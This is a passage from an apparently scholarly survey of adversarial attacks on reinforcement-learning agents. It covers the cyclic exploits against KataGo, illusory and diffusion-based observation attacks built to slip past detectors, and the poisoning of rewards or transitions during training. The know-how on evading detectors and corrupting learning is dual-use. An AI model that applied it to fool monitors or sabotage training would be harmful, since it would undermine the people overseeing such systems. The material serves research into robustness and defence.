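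The new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. This is closer to ordinary blocking, so the retraining may have removed the easiest way to confuse the runner.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

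KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before choosing a move, the program searches by trying out promising sequences, evaluating the resulting positions and concentrating on those that look best. The number of visits measures how much it searches. With no search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

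The attacker had grey-box access to KataGo. It trained its own network from random starting weights in games against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions left out KataGo's own search, which would have taken too much compute to simulate, but they were accurate enough.

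The attacker first trained against early versions of KataGo, which its developers had published, because it would have learned little about winning if it lost every game. As its win rate rose, it moved to stronger versions and more search.

#### The pass attack

The first attack exploited the way a game ends. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo held most of the territory. Human players would usually agree that these stones were dead and remove them. But under the rules KataGo was trained and configured to use, stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and an empty area bordered by both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

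The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with only eight visits, but recovered to 88% when the adversary fully simulated that search.

This is arguably a scoring technicality that shows little about KataGo's understanding of Go. It was also easy to fix. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

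#### The cyclic attack

They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place and got a quite different adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

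| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without it | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without it | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Without it | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the drop from 97% could not.

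The adversary beats KataGo but is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Searching beyond 600 visits doesn't help it, which suggests that it wins through a particular trap and not through deeper calculation. Training it took as much computing as a single V100 graphics processor does in about 2,223 days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In concurrent work, Timbers and coauthors used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier self-play program. Their attack won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, though it is less certain that the victim was superhuman at that setting. Lan and coauthors added two stones to the board to make KataGo play badly. Wang and coauthors object that an attacker who can place an opponent's stones has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

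#### Why a ring of stones causes trouble

A group of stones is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Some points look like eyes but aren't, because the opponent can eventually force the player to fill them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a rule of thumb based on the neighbouring corner points usually distinguishes real eyes from false ones. The rule fails when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo's network seems to apply patterns to them that work for ordinary groups.

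A more specific hypothesis appears in a discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an analysis of another program, Leela Zero. A network may count eyes by passing partial counts from stone to neighbouring stone. In a ring, the same partial count could go round several times, so the network would count one eye, or part of one, as several. This would explain the extreme confidence, because groups with two or more eyes almost always survive. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network responded very differently. This gives researchers a place to look for the fault but doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

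### From a trained adversary to a human player

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

A person can adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's coauthors, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by somebody else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

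Pelrine did not need to see the bot's weights or query its network. An attacker can therefore develop an exploit on a public system, where they can practise freely, and use it against a private one that shares the weakness. Keeping a network secret prevents only attacks that must be developed on that network.

### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. This training soon stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a defended network from May 2023, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

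In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They asked whether a defended program would still make blunders that humans easily avoid, and how much computing a new attacker would need. The visits in the table are the victim's.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
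| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the same | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

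#### Training on known attack positions

By the end of 2023, KataGo had received over twice as much of this training as the May network, but Tseng and colleagues still found a cyclic attack that beat it. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, so the defence had made the attack considerably less reliable.

They also found the gift attack, which involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computing as training the victim, but the attack weakened more at high visit counts than the cyclic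 attacks did.

KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data in early 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary. It builds larger, more elongated rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when that network used 65,536 visits. They report that retraining an adversary took as little as 8% of the compute used for the defence. The defended network had learned to handle the rings in its training data but not rings in general.

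#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

If a new attack can always get past the defence, a defender might keep finding attacks and training against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% of them against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. Yet the adversary from the final round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and it had used only 26% as much compute as the victim. All the adversaries exploited rings of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human would barely notice these differences.

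A real attacker wouldn't have the eight intermediate versions of KataGo to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against the final version only, starting from an early form of the original cyclic adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's compute.

But this attacker did badly when the victim searched more. It needed slightly more than four times as much computing when the victim's visits rose from 256 to 1,024, and its win rate eventually levelled off at 4% against 4,096 visits. The original adversary had rapidly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at such levels of search. So the defence did make a new attack harder, at least for an attacker without access to the intermediate versions, and publishing a program's whole training history probably makes attacks easier.

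Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods would let defenders train against many more examples. This might work, though attackers could also use the same methods.

#### Replacing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring regions. This might make it poor at handling rings of stones, because no small region shows that the stones form a loop. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans.

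The non-convolutional Go agent lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits, and 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played it. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent with a reason to build rings of stones, but they didn't test another way of training.

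In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper, Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original cyclic adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of them and the mixed network in 24%. But they trained both networks on human games, not through self-play, and didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old adversaries.

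### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and its strength ratings use games between varied networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". Later in 2026 the project adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is an improvement in normal games, and the results from 2024 give little reason to expect that it also protects KataGo from an opponent trained to exploit it.

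In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because of the added training examples. Wu still considers the problem unsolved. The outcome of a fight between surrounded groups depends on their sizes, eyes and shared empty points, and these combine in far too many ways for any training set to cover. People can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of almost every variation.

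信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin started with a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was a contest over territory, without a fierce fight in the middle. The match therefore tested ordinary strength, and Shin needed help to make it even. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and won.

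### Bystanders, partners and card players

An attacker can be a neutral agent rather than the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this case in open systems with many participants. A car that shares the road with the victim would be an example. The reduction to a one-player problem still works if the other participants' policies are fixed as well as the victim's.

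Gleave and colleagues avoided cooperative tasks because even a perfect policy can fail with a bad partner. For example, if two cooks share a kitchen and one blocks the only path to the stove, they can't make dinner. An adversary trained to minimise the shared reward will find this kind of sabotage, but its success is not evidence about the quality of the other cook's policy.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversary to be rational, meaning its behaviour must make sense with some possible partner. For example, a cook who always passes plates across the counter is rational because that works well with a partner who expects it. If the victim leaves the plates there, it has failed to cope with a reasonable way of working. The method found weaknesses of this kind, without using sabotage, in fixed policies for a simulated kitchen and a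 game called STORM. Several standard methods of adversarial training failed in STORM because the agents learned to sabotage their own reward.

Training an adversary for each victim is also slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative, MADRID, which searches for situations where a multi-agent policy performs badly instead of training an opponent. This can expose a weakness quickly, but an attacker would still have to bring about the situation through legal play.

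In card games, an attacker can't see the victim's hand but can still exploit a frozen policy, as a small betting game shows. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The victim draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and may bet another chip. If it bets, the opponent must match the bet or fold. If it doesn't, the card decides who takes the pot.

With perfect play, the victim bets on every winning card and bluffs on a third of the losing ones, which earns it an average of 1/3 chip per hand. If its frozen policy never bluffs, an opponent who always folds to a bet loses one chip when the victim has a winning card and gains one when it has a losing card. The victim's average then falls to zero, so its exploitability is 1/3. The same opponent would lose a chip on every hand to a player who always bets.

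In small games like this, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Programs that beat professional poker players have been built with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that approaches an equilibrium by reducing each player's regret over past choices. Wang and colleagues suggest this method as a possible alternative to self-play, but note that it is difficult to scale to games with as many positions as Go.

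## Perturbation limits and detectability

Researchers limit what an attacker may change, because an attacker who could show a policy anything would nearly always win, and we would learn little about the policy. Similarly, a driver who sees a recording of an empty road instead of the real one will hit something, however well they drive. What we can conclude from a successful attack therefore depends on the limit.

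For image classifiers, the perturbation budget keeps the change small enough that the correct label stays the same. An attack on a policy's observations doesn't need a budget for this, because it doesn't change the true state or the best action in that state. The budget instead keeps it possible for the victim to find that action. If every observation in B(s), the set the attacker may show in state s, resembles the true one, a policy whose actions vary widely across the set has usually made an avoidable mistake. If B(s) contains every possible observation, none of them is reliable, and the victim in effect faces a different task, choosing actions without observing the state.

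The budget is often also meant to keep the attack hidden. Tekgul and Marchal require the perturbation to have a small norm so that neither a detector nor a person notices it, and they rule out swapping frames or adding random noise as too easy to detect. But a small change can be more noticeable than a large one, so a single number serves both purposes badly.

### Limits that disagree

The most common limit is on the size of the perturbation at each step, and some attackers must also leave most steps unperturbed. Others can make only physically possible changes, such as a pedestrian's movements or a printed patch. A limit can also require the altered image to still show the same situation, or the whole sequence of observations to look statistically normal.

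*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures stealth by the largest change to any number in an observation and by how well a detector recognises the attack. The first measure can't be applied to one of the methods it compares against, which replaces an agent's actions instead of perturbing observations. Another method, which perturbs every agent in a team, did nearly as much damage as the paper's own attack, which perturbs one agent at a time, but was the least stealthy.

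*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of perturbations that satisfy one limit but not another. In one, PGD with a budget of 15/255 adds plainly visible noise to the camera image of a simulated car, but the pedestrians on the crossing stay where they are, so the car should still brake. In another, an iterative version of Huang and colleagues' method attacks Freeway with a budget of only 1/255. The altered frames are almost identical to the true ones, but two detectors that measure the change from each frame to the next both flag the attack.

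Neither detector caught a one-degree rotation of every frame, even though it made the frames much less similar to the true ones. The same rotation lowered an undefended DQN's Pong score from 21 to −20. However, the detection results give only one verdict per attack, not a detection rate. Both detectors also missed PGD with the same budget of 1/255, so the method they caught may have only just crossed the threshold.

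### Illusory attacks

A better detector can check whether the observations follow from the agent's actions. If an agent pushes a cart to the right, the next observations should show the cart accelerating to the right. An ordinary attacker chooses each false observation for the damage it will do, without making it fit the previous one, so the sequence soon shows physically impossible motion.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turn this into a limit on the attacker. Let ρ be the probability distribution over the victim's sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attacker ν. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's expected return subject to

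$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) = E_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\log\dfrac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \varepsilon$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left measures how strongly, on average, a normal sequence τ favours "no attack" over "attack". Here ε limits this evidence, not the size of a pixel change. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack that changes something but has zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

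A one-step example shows what the attacker gives up. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim earns 1 point if its action suits the state and 0 otherwise. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and will notice over enough episodes. A perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 but only half the time in state 2. The victim sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as it should, and still earns 1/3 of a point on average. (Franzmeyer and colleagues' version of the example has a return of 1 without an attack and 1/6 under the illusory one.)

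In longer tasks, the attacker has to remember what it has already shown, because the limit covers the whole history. The earlier result that at least one strongest attack depends only on the current state therefore no longer applies.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attacks rely on the symmetry of the starting positions in their four tasks. The attacker first shows the victim the mirror image of the true start. It then runs a simulation from that false start, feeding in the victim's actions and showing the victim the simulated observations. In the cart-and-pole task, the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

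They also used reinforcement learning to train ε-illusory attackers with a limit on the perturbation at each step, and compared them with SA-RL under the same limit. The victims had a detector that was trained on unattacked episodes and gave a false alarm in about 3% of them. Each cell below gives the victim's reward and, in brackets, how often the detector raised an alarm.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
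|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Avoiding detection made the attack much less damaging in HalfCheetah but barely weakened it in CartPole. The perfect attack did little harm in Hopper, which shows that false observations can be consistent without doing much damage.

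Only the perfect attacks are guaranteed to be undetectable. To train the others, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the divergence with a rough estimate, the squared distance between each false observation and the one the physics predicts from the previous false observation. They also adjusted the threshold to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so the low detection rates apply to a detector the attacker had prepared for. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3% of normal episodes but none under the ε-illusory attack. The false observations may have been unusually regular, which a different detector could pick up.

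Franzmeyer and colleagues also score the attacks as if detection cancelled all the damage in an episode. By that measure, SA-RL does almost no damage. But in CartPole, SA-RL ended the episode after about nine steps, so detection may come too late to keep the pole from falling.

In a small study, ten graduate students watched short clips of two of the tasks and marked those in which the system seemed different from how it appeared in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the clips with SA-RL attacks, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks, and 34% of those with no attack.

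### Changing what an image means

The learned illusory attacks worked on observations of at most 17 numbers. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that the method doesn't scale to images, and propose an attack called SHIFT that does. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in steps.

The attacker trains a diffusion model on normal play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker adjusts each denoising step so that the image pushes the victim towards an action with a low Q-value in the true state. The attacker also adjusts each step to keep the image realistic, using a second network that reconstructs normal frames well and abnormal ones badly. The attacker needs the victim's policy and the true state at every step, but can reuse the diffusion model against other policies in the same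 environment.

SHIFT has two versions, and both make a car approaching a crossing drive on. SHIFT-O continues from the true history but removes the pedestrians. SHIFT-I continues from the frames it has already shown and makes it look as if the car has passed the crossing.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe a trilemma. An attacker wants to change the meaning of the image, fit what the victim has just seen and stay close to reality, but existing attacks achieve only two of these goals. SHIFT-O makes pedestrians vanish between frames, so it fits the history imperfectly. SHIFT-I produces images that are consistent with the history but drift away from reality, so a single true frame could expose the attack. Small norm-bounded perturbations fit the history and stay close to reality, but do not change the meaning of the image.

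Defences designed for norm-bounded attacks did badly against SHIFT. SA-DQN trains the policy to respond almost identically to slightly different observations. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models of their own to reconstruct the true frame. The table gives average returns over ten runs, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I, with every frame attacked.

| Victim | Pong | Freeway | Driving simulator |
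|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14 / −20.6 | 22 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

For comparison, DP-DQN's return in Freeway was 29 under both PGD and PA-AD with a budget of 15/255. The denoising defences can remove even heavy noise, but they have no basis for removing a realistic extra car.

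Sun, Liu and colleagues also limited the attacks to a quarter of the steps, choosing those with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. This gap measures the stakes more directly than Lin and colleagues' confidence rule does. In the shooting game Doom, SHIFT-O then left DMBP with 65 points, compared with 75 for an unattacked DQN, while SHIFT-I pushed it down to −256. But SHIFT-I also shows invented frames between its attacks to keep the sequence consistent, and these don't count towards the quarter, so the two versions weren't held to the same limit on altered frames.

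Whether SHIFT reveals a fault in the policy depends on the information the policy has received. Under SHIFT-O, the pedestrians were visible a moment earlier, and a policy that remembered them could still brake. If SHIFT-I has controlled the only camera for long enough, no policy could detect that the car hasn't reached the crossing. The remedy then is another sensor or a secure connection to the camera, not better training.

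The attack's slowness is also a practical weakness. Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds, which Sun, Liu and colleagues consider fast enough for real time, but an Atari agent normally makes a decision about every 0.07 seconds.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. Their detector runs the policy on both the predicted and the received frame, and flags an attack if the action probabilities differ too much. When it does, the agent acts on the predicted frame, so it can keep operating under attack.

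Lin, Liu and colleagues' detector, which relies on a prediction from earlier frames, worked better than three detectors designed for image classifiers on five Atari games with half the frames under attack. The earlier frames may also be perturbed, but the researchers expected this to have little effect on the prediction because the attacker had designed the perturbations to fool the policy. They assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector.

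The defence was fragile even without such knowledge. Tekgul and Marchal tested it on a DQN playing Pong, with a perturbation budget of 0.01. It restored the score to the full 21 under FGSM, but only to about 0 under their two universal perturbations, and a third universal attack still reduced the score to −21. A plausible reason is that a pattern present in every earlier frame carries over into the predicted frame.

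Their own detector monitors the agent's actions rather than the images. It learns how often one action follows another in normal play, and raises an alarm when the current episode departs too far from that pattern. It caught every attack in Pong without a false alarm, but was less reliable in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before it has taken enough actions for detection. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it by perturbing fewer frames, though the attack would then do less damage.

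Attackers can build the defender's test into their own objective. One of the attacks that Wang and colleagues compared with CIVA adds a penalty for departing from a predicted clean frame, which is a simple image version of the illusory idea. An attacker might also target the predictor. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) proposes attacks that make a learned model of the environment predict the consequences of a different action from the one the agent took. A detector that relied on such a model would then compare observations with the wrong predictions.

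Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a defender can be sure of winning this contest. Their detector needs only the agent's value estimates. After each step, it calculates

$d = Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')$

which averages about zero if the reported states follow the real dynamics. In the toy MDP, playing ON in S gives 7 − 2 − 5 = 0. If an attacker who doesn't know the rules reports that the agent is back in S, worth 10, the result is 7 − 2 − 10 = −5. The detector averages d for each state and action, and raises the alarm if any average is larger than the errors in the agent's own Q-values could explain.

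Let ē be an upper bound on those errors, and Φ the smallest error in expected value, over all states and actions, that results from the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the dynamics. Without an attack, the averages eventually stay within (1 + γ)ē of zero. Under attack, they are at least Φ − (1 + γ)ē away from it. The detector can therefore guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms only if

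$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\bar e$

With γ = 0.99, the attacker's error has to be about four times the agent's. An attacker who knows the dynamics perfectly has Φ = 0, so the guarantee no longer applies, which is consistent with the perfect illusory attack. The result also holds only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee an alarm before the damage is done.

### Can real attackers edit a sensor stream?

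Gleave and colleagues argue that an attacker usually can't modify a victim's observations directly, so they studied attacks through another agent's behaviour. Lin, Liu and colleagues, who do study perturbations, tested their detector on Atari games partly because attacking a physical robot's observations at every time step remains difficult.

A norm-bounded attack can also be interpreted without assuming an attacker. Gleave and colleagues cite an argument by Uesato and coauthors that the norm limit is a convenient local approximation to the true worst-case risk. On this view, ε is the largest error a sensor might make, and the attack finds the most harmful error within that limit.

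This is a good reason to run such tests, provided that the budget reflects the sensor's real errors. Shi and colleagues' 3-degree limit on a walking robot's orientation error meets this condition, because real errors came close to it. A budget of 1/255 per pixel chosen by convention has no such basis. Accidental errors also rarely combine in the most harmful way. On the simulated Ant robot, random noise did far less damage than the PA-AD attack with the same budget. The worst case matters to someone certifying a surgical robot, but it doesn't reliably predict how often an ordinary sensor fault will cause trouble.

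The objection applies best to cars on public roads, trading programs and game players, whose attackers act in the victim's environment but cannot access its data. The natural limit on these attackers is what physics or the rules allow, which a norm barely measures. Attacks on the data are more realistic where measurements travel over a network to a distant controller, as in cloud robotics and industrial plants. Rani and Franceschetti point to the attack on Ukraine's power grid and to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, although neither involved a reinforcement-learning policy.

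In their model, however, the intruder also sends commands to the plant and so doesn't need to make the policy choose a bad action. The false readings only keep the controller from detecting the attack. Observation attacks that steer the policy matter most when an intruder can write to the sensor channel but not to the actuators.

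## Attacks that corrupt learning

An attacker who reaches a reinforcement-learning system before its policy is frozen can change the policy itself by corrupting the rewards, the environment's responses or the stored experience from which the agent learns. The attacker does not need to be present afterwards. The learning algorithm still works as designed, but the corruption makes it solve a different problem from the one its designers intended.

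In supervised learning, an attacker can poison a classifier just by relabelling its training examples. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on training-time attacks, notes that the same method works on an agent that imitates recorded actions, because the attacker can replace those actions. Most reinforcement learners don't copy actions, so the attacker has to manipulate their experience to make a bad action appear to earn the most reward.

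### One optimisation inside another

Let M be the true MDP and M̂ the corrupted one that the learner experiences. The attacker solves

$\min_{\hat M}\ \mathrm{cost}(M,\hat M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\hat M} \ \text{ and } \ \hat\pi \in \Pi^\dagger$

In the inner optimisation, the learner finds the policy π̂ with the highest value in the corrupted MDP. In the outer one, the attacker looks for the smallest corruption that makes the learner choose a policy in Π†, the set of policies the attacker would accept.

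Π† contains a single policy if the attacker wants to teach that policy, or every policy whose true return is low enough if the attacker wants to prevent learning. Sun, Huo and Huang argue in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) that preventing learning is usually harder if the attacker doesn't know the environment. The attacker must first solve a separate learning problem to discover which behaviour is bad, and then teach that behaviour.

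The formula assumes that the attacker chooses one corruption and the learner then optimises. An online learner instead alternates between collecting experience and updating its policy. The attacker therefore has to act before the learner's future experience exists, and each corruption changes what the learner will try next.

### The two-state example, poisoned

In the toy MDP, suppose the attacker makes BAD appear to give a reward of 9 instead of −20 throughout training. The agent learns that ON followed by BAD is worth 2 + 9 = 11, which is more than the 10 it gets from STOP. At deployment the true rewards return, and the frozen policy receives 2 − 20 = −18 with no attacker present.

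The attacker has other options. In the table, the total change is the sum of the changes to all the rewards, and the running cost is the corruption needed in each training episode after the agent starts following the new policy without exploring.

| False rewards | Total change | Running cost | Learned policy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD pays 9 | 29 | 29 | ON, then BAD | −18 |
| QUIT pays 11 | 11 | 11 | QUIT | 0 |
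| STOP and QUIT pay −19, GOOD pays −21 | 74 | 0 | ON, then BAD | −18 |

Making the bad actions look good takes a smaller change than making every alternative look worse, but the attacker has to keep making it. With the second approach, the attacker has to change almost nothing once the agent has stopped trying the alternatives.

The smallest effective attack also depends on how its size is measured. If only the largest change to any single reward counts, the attacker does best by spreading the corruption across several rewards. Raising ON and BAD by 13 and lowering STOP and GOOD by 13 produces the same learned policy as changing BAD alone by 29.

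An attacker can also corrupt learning by secretly replacing the agent's actions. If the attacker carries out QUIT whenever the agent chooses STOP, STOP appears to give a reward of 0. The agent learns to choose ON and then GOOD, and earns 7 at deployment instead of 10. If the attacker also swaps GOOD and BAD in T, BAD appears to give 5 and GOOD −20. The agent then learns to choose ON and then BAD, which together appear to give 7, and earns −18 at deployment. But the attacker has to keep replacing BAD throughout training. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* describes a method that intervenes only when the agent departs from the target policy, and then carries out the worst available action. This method can't teach the agent to choose BAD, because BAD is the worst action in T.

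### Teaching a policy through rewards or transitions

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) works out the smallest change to the environment that teaches a learner a target policy π† when the attacker knows the true MDP. The learner maximises its average reward per step in a task that never ends. The attacker wants π† to earn an average reward at least m higher than that of every other deterministic policy.

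The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the attacker doesn't have to check them all. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough for π† to beat each of its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. For a neighbour that takes action a in state s, they define

$\chi(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ \dfrac{\rho_{s,a} - \rho^\dagger + m}{\mu_{s,a}(s)}\right)$

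where $\rho_{s,a}$ and $\rho^\dagger$ are the average rewards of the neighbour and the target policy, and $\mu_{s,a}(s)$ is the share of its time that the neighbour spends in s. Suppose a neighbour earns 0.3 more per step than the target, spends a tenth of its time in s, and the margin is 0.1. Then χ = (0.3 + 0.1)/0.1 = 4. The change has to be large because the neighbour collects the altered reward on only one step in ten.

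Lowering the reward of every non-target action by its χ always makes the agent learn the target policy, so a reward attack is always feasible if the attacker can change rewards without limit. The size of χ is therefore an upper bound on the smallest reward change that succeeds. The lower bound is α/2 times the largest χ, where α measures how much the possible next states overlap between different states and actions. In a deterministic environment α is usually zero, which makes the lower bound zero and uninformative for a defender.

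Attacking the transitions is harder than attacking the rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that redirects non-target actions towards the state with the lowest expected future reward. It works if the target actions give sufficiently higher immediate rewards, or lead to states with sufficiently higher expected future reward than that worst state. If rewards are nearly equal across all states and actions, no change to the transitions can create the required margin. In a test with four states, reward attacks worked at every margin tested, up to 1, but transition attacks became infeasible above 0.85.

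The same constructions work against an online learner. The attacker supplies rewards or next states from the corrupted MDP and doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, as long as the algorithm's regret (the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start) grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a learner takes non-target actions on a shrinking fraction of steps. If the attacker leaves the target actions' rewards and transitions alone, as in the last row of the toy table, the average amount of corruption per step also shrinks towards zero. In simulations, that average stayed steady when attacks also altered the target actions' rewards or transitions.

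### Watching the learner

The corruption affects learning only through the actions the learner tries. Suppose the toy agent has settled on STOP and explores by choosing a random action 10% of the time. It plays ON in one out of 30 episodes and follows it with BAD in one out of 20 of those, so it receives the false reward for BAD about once in 600 episodes.

An attacker who can see the agent's current value estimates can lead it to T instead of waiting for it to get there. The attacker first exaggerates the reward for ON, so that the agent visits T regularly, and then teaches it BAD there. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general method. The attacker reads the learner's table of Q-values at every step and deals with one target state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the starting point. It uses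 false rewards to guide the agent to that state and teach it the target action, and chooses later false rewards that avoid undoing what the agent has learned.

They compared this adaptive attack with a fixed one, in which the false reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The victim learned to walk along a chain of five states, and the attacker wanted it to walk into the wall at the far end. The fixed attack, which could change each reward by up to 0.2, took about 9,430 steps to impose the target policy. The adaptive attack took about 30 steps, and 13 after further optimisation.

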